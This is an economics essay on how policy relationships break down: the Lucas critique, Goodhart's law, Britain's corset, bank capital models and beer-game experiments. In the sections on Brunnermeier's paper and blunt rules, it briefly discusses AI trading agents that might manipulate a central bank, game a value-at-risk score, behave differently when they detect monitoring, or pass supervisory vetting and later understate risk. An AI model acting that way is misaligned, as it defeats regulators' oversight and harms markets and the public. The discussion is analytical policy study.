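*The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (Romer and Romer, 2002) traces how beliefs affected policy, using records of why officials made their main decisions. Romer and Romer found that officials had a fairly crude but basically sound view of the economy in the 1950s and a more sophisticated but deeply flawed one in the 1960s. Better statistics and models had made officials more confident in the Phillips curve shortly before it broke down.

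### The prediction that it would fail

In December 1967 Milton Friedman told the American Economic Association that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment was only temporary. When the Fed makes borrowing cheaper, shops sell more and firms raise their prices. Workers agreed their pay when they expected stable prices, so labour now costs less relative to what firms charge, and they hire more staff. Then workers notice that their pay buys less and ask for more. Once they get it, firms no longer have a reason to keep the extra staff.

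Unemployment therefore returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which depends on such things as how easily people find out about vacancies and move to where the jobs are. The Fed can push unemployment below the natural rate only while prices rise faster than people expect, and expectations keep catching up. In *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, Hall and Sargent (2017) quote Friedman's summary: "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not."

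Edmund Phelps had published a similar analysis shortly before. He treated the problem as a choice over time, in which low unemployment today leaves the government with a worse trade-off between unemployment and inflation later.

A simple equation shows how this works if the natural rate is 5%:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation and the government holds unemployment at 3%. Inflation is then 2 − 0.5 × (3 − 5), or 3%. If people expect each year's inflation to continue, the same unemployment rate produces 4% inflation the next year and 5% the year after. To return to 2%, the government has to hold unemployment above 5% for a while.

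| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| 6 | 3% | 7% | 2% |

Unemployment averages 5% over the six years, exactly as it would have if the government had left it alone.

Now suppose that firms and workers use AI agents that foresee the policy. Expected inflation then equals actual inflation, and the equation balances only if unemployment is 5%. The agents raise prices and pay in advance, so all the extra spending goes on higher prices and the policy creates no jobs, even in the first year.

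Contracts that fix wages for months would preserve some of the first year's gain, unless agents could also renegotiate pay whenever they liked.

The public's foresight can even leave a country worse off. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) considered a central bank that can always gain a few jobs by surprising people with inflation. People know this, so they expect inflation and raise prices first. The country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. A central bank that could bind itself to a rule would avoid the extra inflation.

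### What happened in the 1970s

A test of Friedman's prediction came soon, when the Fed tightened policy in 1969. If the Phillips curve had held, the rise in unemployment that followed would have brought inflation down. According to Deloitte, unemployment rose from 3.5% to 5.0% in 1970, but inflation also rose, by about half a percentage point.

The old pattern came back in 1971–73, when inflation rose and unemployment fell, then disappeared again in 1974–76. Macmillan's textbook chart *The Phillips Curve from 1961–1981* shows that by the early 1970s, unemployment rates that had once accompanied 2% to 3% inflation came with about twice as much. By 1980 inflation was over 10% and unemployment over 7%. Low unemployment still accompanied rising inflation for the rest of the 1960s, so *Friedman 1968 at 50* (Cochrane, 2018) overstates the speed of the change when it describes the correlation as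 changing the minute that policy pushed on it.

Expectations were only part of the cause. The price of oil also roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which raised both inflation and unemployment. The most useful evidence for Friedman therefore comes from 1970, before the oil shock, when inflation should have fallen according to the Phillips curve but did not.

A wrong theory may not fully explain the policy either. Meltzer, who criticized the Fed's models at the time, doubts in *From Inflation to More Inflation* (2006) that bad theory alone could have kept inflation going, with periodic increases, from 1965 to 1981. Friedman's warning was public for most of that period. The Fed brought inflation down for good only about fifteen years after his speech, once Volcker accepted a deep recession.

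Friedman had guessed that the initial effects of higher inflation would last two to five years, and that full adjustment might take a couple of decades. He expected much faster adjustment after larger changes, such as those in South America. Shopkeepers can ignore 3% inflation, because studying it takes time and ignoring it loses them little money, but they can't ignore 75%. An AI agent that tracks thousands of prices for almost nothing might respond to small changes as quickly as people once responded to very large ones.

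### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the same error affected almost every use of economic models to choose policy. The big forecasting models of the time had roughly this form:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, random shocks)

Here θ stands for all the numbers that economists estimated from past data, such as the share of each extra dollar of income that families spend. To compare two tax policies, economists ran the model with each one and kept θ the same.

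But θ describes decisions, and people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new rule for setting taxes or interest rates, people who understand it will decide differently. The correct version of the model is therefore:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ(policy rule), random shocks)

Economists can use data from years when the government followed one rule to estimate θ under that rule. To predict θ under a different rule, they also need to know why people chose as they did.

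Hall and Sargent cite Sargent's example from American football. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards, and if it is doing badly, it usually kicks the ball away on the fourth. If the league allowed only three attempts, teams would start kicking on the third. Predicting this requires understanding why teams kick, because past statistics on third attempts would not show it, however many seasons they covered.

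Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters constantly re-estimated them and largely ignored data from before 1947, which allowed the models to keep up with gradual changes in behaviour. But a model that accurately forecasts next year under the current policy rule can still be useless for choosing a new rule.

The critique also implies that a policy can do more than expected, as in Lucas's own example of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Earlier estimates treated each change in the credit as permanent, but a company that expects the credit to disappear next year has a much stronger reason to order now. With a capital cost of 14% a year and equipment that wears out at 15% a year, a frequent but always short-lived credit raises investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. If the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the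 ratio is about 4.5. Lucas expected slower investment decisions to reduce these ratios somewhat.

For the Phillips curve, Lucas imagined sellers who see the price of their own product immediately but learn the general price level later. When a baker can charge more for bread, it may be because people want more bread, which is a good reason to bake more, or because all prices are rising, which is not. The baker estimates how much of a surprise is specific to bread:

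share specific to bread = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. A baker whose price is 10% higher than expected then treats 5 percentage points of the difference as extra demand for bread. If the government keeps using bursts of inflation to stimulate the economy and the second variance grows to nine times the first, the share drops to one tenth and the baker treats only 1 percentage point as extra demand. The trade-off gets weaker because the government keeps using it. In a 1973 study comparing countries, Lucas found that those with high inflation did not have lower unemployment. An AI agent that could see the general price level as it changed would hardly make the baker's mistake.

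Lucas concluded that economists can predict how people will respond to a policy only if the public understands it too. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He preferred announced rules because, he argued, nobody can forecast how people will respond to a series of improvised decisions. He did not claim that rules always produce better results.

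### How much the critique matters in practice

The first tests of Friedman's argument partly contradicted it. Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon added expected inflation to the Phillips curve and found that current inflation rose by less than one point for each one-point rise in expected inflation. That would leave some permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

Lucas and Sargent found a mistake in how these studies measured expectations. Suppose inflation jumps from 2% to 4%, and past jumps have usually faded by half within a year. Sensible people will expect 3% inflation a year later. An economist who assumes that they expect 4% will see wages respond to only half of the assumed change in expectations and conclude that workers don't fully adjust. After the experience of the 1970s, most economists accepted that workers adjust fully in the long run.

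For a long time, economists found little sign that the wider critique mattered as much. Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995) searched the papers that cited Lucas and found almost no evidence that confirmed the critique for a particular economic relationship. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) compared models based only on past data with models that included expectations. Some of the models with expectations were less stable, even though they should hold up better when policy changes.

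Glenn Rudebusch (2005) offered an explanation consistent with the theory. He simulated economies in which people did look ahead and found that changes in Fed policy as large as the historical ones would have altered the estimated relationships only slightly, so an economist with a few decades of data could easily miss the difference.

*Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) applied the standard test of the critique to data from a simulated economy in which the critique was true by construction and quantitatively important. The test checks whether an equation for private behaviour stays the same when the government changes how it sets policy. With samples as small as economists usually have, the test could not detect that the critique held.

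Many such tests also assume that random shocks were equally large before and after the change, and they may miss instability if that assumption is wrong. Failing to find instability is therefore weak evidence against Lucas. Rudebusch's result is more reassuring, but it applies to changes about as large as those in the past. It supports using old estimates to judge a slightly tougher Fed, but not an economy in which software has taken over most pricing and purchasing. Lucas noted that θ can also drift because of new technology, so the estimates could go wrong even if policy stayed the same.

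### Predicting a new rule from old surprises

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf (2023) found a way to predict the effects of some new rules without knowing exactly why people behave as they do. Their method uses past occasions when a central bank surprised people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a jump in oil prices the Fed usually raises its rate by one percentage point, inflation goes up by 2 points and unemployment goes up by 0.8. An official wants to know what would happen if the Fed left its rate alone. On other occasions, an unexpected one-point rate cut lowered unemployment by 0.5 points and raised inflation by 0.3. The official can cancel out the rate rise by adding the effects of this cut to those of the oil shock. The official would then predict that unemployment would go up by 0.3 points and inflation by 2.3.

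In practice a rate rise lasts many months, and people respond on the first day to the rates they expect later. McKay and Wolf therefore combine surprises about today's rate with surprises about future rates, so that the whole path of expected rates matches the new rule from the start. Adding a new surprise every month instead would mean assuming that people never noticed the new rule, which is the error Lucas identified.

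The method assumes that people care about a rule only because of the interest rates it leads them to expect. It also assumes that their responses are roughly proportional, so that a change twice as large has twice the effect. Finally, it requires economists to have measured enough different kinds of surprise to reproduce the new path. They usually have only a few, so McKay and Wolf build the closest match they can.

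Lucas's baker violates the first assumption, because a more erratic policy changes how the baker interprets every price. So would a trading agent that studied the Fed's rule to exploit it. Data on past surprises also reflect how people and human-run firms responded. The method could still work in an agent-run economy, but economists would need to measure new surprises after the agents took over.

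### Brunnermeier's argument that AI makes the problem worse

After 1976, many economists tried to address Lucas's criticism by building models from things that policy would not change, such as what people want and what they can afford. A family that likes a steady standard of living will save most of a one-year tax cut and spend most of a permanent one. An economist who knows this preference can predict both responses, even if the government has tried only one of the tax cuts.

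*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Kansas City Fed's August symposium in Jackson Hole, argues that the critique applies to AI agents in two ways. First, agents may adapt to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly than people, so relationships in past data break down sooner. Second, economists can't repair their models in the usual way, because they can't translate what an agent has learned into stable objectives that a person could write down. An agent's behaviour may change with a new prompt, more training, or a belief that someone is watching.

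Brunnermeier calls the underlying problem asymmetric understanding. It exists when one side can reliably predict how a second side will respond to events and interventions, while the second side's best model of the first is systematically wrong. This differs from ordinary secrecy. For example, a used-car seller may hide a fault, but the buyer knows what a fault is and can hire a mechanic. With asymmetric understanding, the buyer would lack the concepts to understand the mechanic's report.

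Brunnermeier's main example is from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Once the commentators worked out why the move was good, the asymmetry was gone. Brunnermeier is concerned about agents whose reasons people don't work out, or work out only after the damage is done.

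People can rely on some things they can't explain. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. Aspirin's effects are stable whatever a doctor plans, but a trading agent may change its behaviour in response to policymakers' plans.

Central banks are unusually easy for such agents to study, since their speeches, minutes and past decisions are public. Brunnermeier cites a simulation by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) in which language models play the members of the Fed's rate-setting committee. The Fed can't study the agents as easily. It normally infers what investors know and expect from market prices, but this requires understanding how investors turn information into trades.

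The worst case in the paper is an agent that manipulates the Fed. Large investors might borrow so heavily that a rate rise would cause a financial crisis, leaving the Fed unable to raise rates even if inflation required it. Human investors can do this too, but agents might do it more skilfully, and officials might not notice until they could no longer raise rates safely.

Brunnermeier's view conflicts with part of Lucas's advice. Lucas wanted governments to explain their rules so that people's responses would be predictable, but Brunnermeier thinks a predictable central bank can also be easier for agents to exploit. Keeping the rule secret would not solve this, because the agents could infer it from the bank's behaviour. He favours strict, blunt rules and, where a bank needs to be unpredictable, truly random choices within announced limits. He also considers letting central banks bypass markets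 and control credit directly, as some do in poorer countries.

Brunnermeier calls the paper speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. Saphir reported that central bankers at the meeting were more concerned with more immediate questions. But Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said papers like this could help frame the discussion.

One of his own examples also suggests that agents may not always adapt faster. He imagines a trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates, when holding long-term bonds nearly always made money. The system learns to hold such bonds whatever happens and keeps doing so after rates start to rise. If a central bank faced many systems like this, the market would adjust too slowly, and the bank's estimates would be wrong in the other direction.

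### Rajan's replies

Raghuram Rajan, a Chicago economist who once ran India's central bank, doubts that the problem is as new as it sounds. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he points out that humans will have AI too, so the contest would be between people with AI on both sides.

This reply is strong where the agents run on models that anyone can buy, because the Fed could give the same models a draft statement and see how they reacted. It is weaker where a hedge fund has trained its own system and keeps it secret. Brunnermeier expects the market to keep an advantage even if the central bank uses AI. A plausible reason is that the fund can observe more about the Fed than the Fed can about the fund, since the Fed publishes its goals and the fund doesn't have to.

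Rajan also asks whether humans are any easier to understand or better aligned. Banks can't know what borrowers are thinking, so they protect themselves by demanding collateral. Regulators require banks to hold capital against unforeseen losses and can limit how much any one trader borrows. None of these protections depends on knowing why the borrower or trader acted, so they could work on AI agents too.

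They protect against losses, but a central bank also needs to predict how the economy will respond. It has managed this with people partly because there are so many of them that their individual oddities tend to cancel out. Ten thousand copies of one AI model might all make the same odd choice.

Rajan expects differences between models to help here. When he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, they produced noticeably different verses. This is weak evidence about markets, because traders who describe a bond differently can still all sell it. Anand and colleagues, whom both economists cite, compared trading systems directly. According to Brunnermeier, they found that simple learning algorithms coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. This variety makes it harder for agents to act together against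 a central bank, but it doesn't make them easier to forecast.

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can give an agent the same policy announcement a thousand times, change one sentence, and compare its responses, whereas nobody could rerun the 1970s with a different Fed policy. Brunnermeier accepts that such experiments are useful but warns that the results may not hold for another version of the agent or another policy. Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they detect signs of monitoring or testing.

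A central bank would therefore have to repeat these tests whenever firms changed their agents, and ordinary economic data could arrive too late. Prices typically take 29 months to respond fully to a rate rise. If firms replaced the models behind their agents every six months, they would do so four times in that period.

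## Money targets and bank capital rules: how regulated firms adapt to a measure

The unemployment rate still counted the unemployed when the Phillips curve broke down, but a measure can also fail because the people it covers change what goes into it. In the 1970s the British authorities tried to slow the growth of the money supply by limiting bank deposits, but banks and their customers moved business into forms that the official figures left out. Thirty years later, regulators let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and in Germany the estimates were too low.

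### The corset

Britain abolished its ceilings on bank lending in 1971 and relied more on interest rates. Past data suggested that people held less money when rates rose, so officials expected to control the money supply by changing rates. But M3, a measure of money made up mostly of cash and bank deposits, grew by 28% in 1973 while banks' base rates climbed to 13%.

The Bank of England's *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982) explains how higher rates could even increase M3. Banks were slow to change their overdraft rates but constantly changed the rate they paid on large deposits. When rates were rising, a big company could sometimes borrow from one bank at, say, 12% and deposit the money at another for 13%. The company profited, and M3 rose by the full amount of the loan without anyone buying anything.

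In December 1973 the Bank of England introduced a scheme known as the corset. Each bank could increase its interest-bearing deposits by a set percentage. A bank that exceeded this limit had to leave money with the Bank of England at no interest. From late 1974 the required deposit was 5% of the first three percentage points of excess growth, 25% of the next two and 50% of anything beyond. In the top band, a bank that paid 16% for an extra £100 could lend only £50 of it, so it had to charge 32% on that loan to cover the interest.

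The Bank used the corset three times before abolishing it in June 1980. Banks bid less aggressively for deposits, as the Bank intended, and few paid large penalties until the last months. But they found other ways to arrange loans.

Suppose a manufacturer wanted £1 million for three months and a pension fund had £1 million to deposit. Normally a bank would take the deposit and make the loan. Under the corset, the manufacturer could instead write an IOU, known as a bill. The bank guaranteed the bill for a fee, and the pension fund bought it. The manufacturer got its money and the bank still carried the risk of default. But the bank took no deposit, so the transaction did not count towards the corset or the money supply.

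Bills of this kind held outside the banks grew from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2.7 billion in the second quarter of 1980. Banks too small for the corset to cover also grew unusually fast. After Britain abolished exchange controls in October 1979, companies could deposit and borrow pounds abroad. The Bank's governor asked British banks not to use this route, but the request did not cover foreign banks.

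Banks also prepared for the corset's return. Because the limit was a percentage of existing deposits, a bank that expected a new corset had a reason to take in as many deposits as it could beforehand. Hansard (1978) records a Treasury minister, Denzil Davies, warning in February 1978 that a new corset might use deposit figures from before its announcement, and the one introduced that June did. This made a last-minute rush for deposits pointless, but banks still had a reason to keep deposits high whenever they thought the corset might return.

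When the corset ended, much of the business returned. Interest-bearing deposits rose by about 14% in a month. Sterling M3, the money measure the government was targeting, rose by more than 7% in three months, when the target for the whole year was 7% to 11%. Officials could not tell how much of the increase was old lending coming back into the figures, so they risked either ignoring a real credit boom or punishing borrowers for loans that had existed all along.

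The Bank of England doubted that including bills in the corset would have helped, because large companies could have started lending to one another directly. Analysts could at least count the bills and add them back to M3. The Bank thought temporary controls might have some real effect, since people need time and money to set up alternative markets. AI agents that could find a lender and draft a contract in minutes would shorten the time needed to set up such markets.

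Sterling M3 remained a poor guide to inflation after the corset ended. It often grew faster than the government wanted in the early 1980s, yet inflation fell from about 18% in 1980 to below 5% in 1983. The main reason was now that deregulation and high interest on deposits had changed how much money people chose to keep in banks, rather than evasion. The government suspended the target in 1985 and had dropped it by 1987.

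### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, drew the lesson from the early part of this experience that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, came later and is stronger, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

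The Lucas critique applies to any relationship that depends on how people behave, whether or not anyone uses it as a measure. When firms order equipment early because a tax credit is about to expire, the statistics still count the equipment correctly. Goodhart's law concerns a quantity that someone is trying to control. People then have a reason to change the figure, and they may do so without changing what officials care about, as the manufacturer did by borrowing through a bill.

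The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law overlap. Goodhart's law also applies to a government that used the Phillips curve to choose its unemployment rate, because the government was using a statistical regularity for control. But an economist responding to the Lucas critique needs a better account of how people will react to a policy, while an official dealing with Goodhart's law needs another way to measure the same thing, preferably with a figure that nobody gains by changing.

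### How a lower estimate reduces a bank's capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders. A bank that funds €100 of loans with €8 of capital and €92 of deposits can lose €8 before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return on their money and the government may cover part of a very large loss.

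The first Basel accord, an international agreement of 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. It had only a few risk weights, so a €100 loan to a company generally required €8 of capital, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer them. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks with approved models use their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year.

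The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out how an estimate becomes a capital requirement:

capital = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default. LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and R reflects how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. N is the normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term that starts with N converts the average default rate into the rate in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula then subtracts average losses, which the bank should cover out of its income.

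The table compares PD estimates of 1% and 0.5% for a €10 million loan, lent for two and a half years to a large company that offers no collateral. The example uses the simpler version of the approach, in which regulators set LGD at 45% and the bank supplies only PD.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss at 45% of each defaulted loan | 6.3% | 4.4% |
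| After subtracting the average loss | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| After the maturity adjustment | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Capital for the €10 million loan | €740,000 | €560,000 |

The lower estimate saves the bank about €180,000 of capital on the same loan to the same company. With the original €740,000, it could now lend about €13.3 million.

### What German banks reported

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used German loan records from 2008 to 2012 to test whether banks' estimates were accurate. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45, mostly very large ones, adopted the new model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank's capital was based on its own estimates for some loans and on the older, fixed weights for others, though it reported estimates for both.

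Many companies borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but sometimes only one of them could hold less capital by reporting a low figure. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected how much capital the bank had to hold.

The averages for all the loans show the same pattern.

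| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The interest rates are the most revealing figures, because a bank loses money if it charges too little for risk. Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the risk was higher. Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a small part of the sample, but the difference also appeared when they compared loans to the same company.

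The errors were also larger where banks had more to gain. In the formula, a small cut in PD reduces required capital most when PD is already low. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower estimates for the same company than better-capitalised banks. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the part of these loans not covered by collateral by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

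The default estimates stayed too low throughout the recovery, and estimates that did not affect capital had no such bias. The financial crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the bias, even though models based on calmer years would underestimate defaults in a recession.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. The banks did not lower their default estimates for existing loans when the new approach began to apply to them, where supervisors would probably have noticed the change. But by 2009, banks had underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. A loan officer with doubts about a company's managers could leave those doubts out of the model's inputs. Some of the error may also have been innocent. If the most optimistic of several banks offers a company the best terms and wins its business,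 the default estimates on loans actually made will be too low on average, even if every bank is honest.

Supervisors had approved all these models. The Basel rules published by the Bank for International Settlements forbid banks to choose between rating systems in order to minimise capital, but the German banks did not need to do that. The models that determined capital ranked borrowers by default risk well, slightly better than the other models did, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. Supervisors examined models one at a time, and each model covered too few defaults to prove a bias. They also did not see the interest rates.

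### The case for a cruder rule

*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane, then a senior official at the Bank of England, and Vasileios Madouros, argued that regulators should stop trying to match the complexity of banks. The title refers to a dog's ability to catch a frisbee without calculating its flight. Estimating the many parameters of a complicated model requires long records, and banks rarely have enough crises in their data. Each extra parameter also gives a bank something else to adjust in its own favour.

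The usual simple alternative is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for risk. A bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If its models give those assets an average risk weight of 25%, its risk-weighted ratio is 16%, twice the Basel minimum of 8%. The bank looks very safe by the risk-weighted ratio, but a 4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

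*Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (David Aikman and colleagues, 2014) tested the two measures on data from the end of 2006, shortly before the financial crisis, for more than a hundred large banks around the world. The leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed or needed rescuing from those that survived.

This evidence comes from only one crisis, and the leverage ratio may have predicted failure so well partly because few regulators were using it. In 2006 most countries regulated banks through the risk-weighted ratio and had no leverage requirement, so many of the banks had spent years improving their risk-weighted ratios and had much less reason to manage their leverage ratios. Because of Goodhart's law, the leverage ratio could become less informative as a binding rule.

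A leverage rule also ignores differences in risk, a fault that Basel II was meant to correct. If every €100 of assets requires €3 of capital, a bank earns more on that capital from a risky company loan at 7% than from a government bond at 2%. A bank with mostly safe assets has to hold capital that it hardly needs. The corset was similarly crude because it set the same growth limit for an expanding bank with good customers as for a stagnant one.

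Evidence from Europe suggests that banks take a little more risk in response to a minimum leverage ratio. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang (2017) found that banks with low leverage ratios moved slightly towards riskier assets when they expected the requirement, but the extra capital they raised more than offset the added risk.

### Using two rules together

Basel III, the next version of the accord, keeps the risk-weighted requirement and adds a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. A bank has to meet both:

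required capital = the larger of (8% × risk-weighted assets) and (3% × total assets)

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets with a true average risk weight of 50%, so it needs €4 billion of capital. If it understates the risk so that the average weight falls to 30%, the risk-weighted rule would require only €2.4 billion, but the leverage rule would still require €3 billion. If the bank buys riskier assets and reports them honestly at an average weight of 80%, the leverage rule would still require €3 billion, but the risk-weighted rule would require €6.4 billion. To get around both rules, the bank would have to take more risk and also hide it.

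Banks can still game the rules to some extent. The bank in this example can cut its required capital by €1 billion by understating its average risk weight as 37.5% instead of 50%. Below 37.5%, the leverage rule sets the requirement. A bank with very safe assets can add risk up to the same point without needing more capital.

A simple rule can also limit a complicated one directly. According to the BIS, Basel II began with a temporary floor of this kind. Banks using their own models had to hold at least 95% of the capital that the 1988 rules required, and this minimum later fell to 90% and then 80%. Basel III includes a permanent floor of 72.5% of what the standard weights would require. A bank's estimates still affect its requirement above the floor, but they cannot reduce the requirement below it.

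Neither combination covers business that moves outside the banks, as British lending did through bills. Brunnermeier notes that finely tuned bank regulation has encouraged risk to move into parts of the financial system where regulators see less.

### Blunt rules for AI systems

Brunnermeier worries that AI agents may understand regulators better than regulators understand the agents. He concludes that agents can exploit every threshold and exception in a finely tuned rule, and that whoever writes the rule has to anticipate how. He does not think regulators can solve this by having their own AI write more elaborate rules, because the public would not understand such rules.

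He gives the example of a trading system that has to maximise returns while keeping value-at-risk, a standard risk measure, below a limit. At the 99% level, value-at-risk is the loss that a trader should exceed on only one day in a hundred. It doesn't measure how much larger the loss might be on that day. Suppose a strategy earns €1 million on 995 days out of 1,000 and loses €500 million on each of the other five. It loses about €1.5 million a day on average, but its value-at-risk shows no loss. A system trying to maximise its score could settle on such a strategy without intending to deceive, especially if its training data contained none of the bad days.

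A blunt alternative would limit the total size of the system's positions, regardless of how risky its models estimated them to be. Officials would also have to be barred from making exceptions, because agents could learn when to expect them. Brunnermeier concedes that such rules "tax good and bad risk alike" and calls them a retreat. A safer trading system would face the same limit as a riskier one, so the rule would give owners no reason to make their systems safer.

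For those unwilling to accept this tradeoff, he suggests that supervisors vet the AI models that financial firms use, with Basel II's approval of bank models as a template. The German evidence suggests that vetting alone would be weak protection. Supervisors there examined models that were designed to be examined, and still missed a large bias that appeared mainly in loans made after the reform. An AI system that behaved well during approval could similarly start to underestimate risk once low estimates became profitable. Supervisors would need to keep comparing its estimates with outcomes, and with figures that the firm has its own reasons to get right, such as interest rates.

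A blunt rule can still fail if people can provide the same service outside it. The corset was fairly blunt and had published penalties, but it failed mainly for this reason. A position limit on AI traders at banks would have the same weakness if hedge funds could run the same systems without a limit. Rajan wants more experience and debate before regulators change policy.

Strictness is also hard to maintain in an emergency. In April 2020, when the pandemic had put markets under strain, the Fed temporarily let large banks leave US government bonds and their deposits at the Fed out of their leverage calculations, because the leverage rule was discouraging them from holding more of both. Brunnermeier accepts that discretion is most valuable in unforeseen events, which a strict rule cannot provide for. But an agent that had studied 2020 might expect the same relief next time and build up its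 holdings of government bonds in advance, making it harder for the Fed to refuse.

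## Supply-chain experiments: how people and AI agents handle delayed feedback

A correction that nobody evades can still fail because it takes effect too late. People whose actions take effect after a delay have to keep track of both the problem and what has already been done about it. Experiments since the 1980s show that people do this badly, even when the task is simple and they can see all the relevant figures. AI agents make some of the same mistakes, although the better ones lose much less money.

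Delay can also make control mathematically impossible. If a problem grows by itself and officials respond only to how large it was some time ago, they cannot contain it when the delay exceeds a certain length, however strongly they act.

### The beer distribution game

Business schools have used the beer distribution game since the 1960s. Four players run a beer supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above or, at the factory, how much to brew. An order takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs $1 a week. The team wants the lowest total cost, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what drinkers buy.

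Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed games played by students and business executives at MIT. The only disturbance to the supply chain was in customer demand, which rose from four cases of beer a week to eight in week 5 and stayed there.

Orders nevertheless swung wildly, and the swings grew at each step away from the drinkers, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. On average, the largest weekly order was 15 cases for the retailer, 19 for the wholesaler, 27 for the distributor and 32 for the factory. Players ran out of beer, and their unfilled orders peaked at an average of 35 cases. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and their stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases, which few customers wanted.

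The average team spent $2,028. A simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had would have cost $204, and the true minimum may be lower. Sterman kept only the 11 of 48 games that had reliable records, and those teams had probably played slightly better than the rest.

### Orders already on their way

Suppose a factory manager is 12 cases of beer short and each week starts brewing two-thirds of the shortfall, or 8 cases. Beer takes three weeks to brew, so the manager is still 12 short the next week and the week after, and starts 8 more cases each time. A total of 24 cases arrive to fill a gap of 12.

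Sterman found that most players made this mistake. He compared it to ordering dinner again every time the waiter passes, because you are still hungry. A simple rule described their orders well:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the undelivered beer that the player takes into account. Costs were lowest when both were 1. A player who counts all the undelivered beer can safely correct the whole gap at once. But the average β was only 0.34, and five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their undelivered beer.

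Two of the factories show how much this matters. One manager ignored the beer already on its way and ordered 65% of the shortfall every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and it later had 69 cases in stock. At the other factory, the distributor's orders rose to 50, but the manager counted all the beer on its way and ordered only 35% of the shortfall each week, so the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

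After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought consumers had bought. Most drew a large wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed their losses on this imagined demand, and many said that better forecasts would have helped. Officials who made the same mistake would treat the effects of their own earlier policy as new shocks and respond to those too.

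### Managing a simulated economy

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes a companion experiment in which players could not blame their results on missing information, as beer game players can. The 49 players included economists, company presidents, and students trained in economics or control theory. Each ran the part of a simulated economy that makes machines and other capital goods. The screen showed every variable, including undelivered orders, and there was no time limit.

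Every turn represented two years, and the player decided how much new capacity to order. The machine makers needed machines too, so ordering capacity also added to demand. Orders from the rest of the economy rose once, from 450 units to 500, and stayed there. About 556 units of capacity were then enough to fill those orders and replace the machine makers' own machines.

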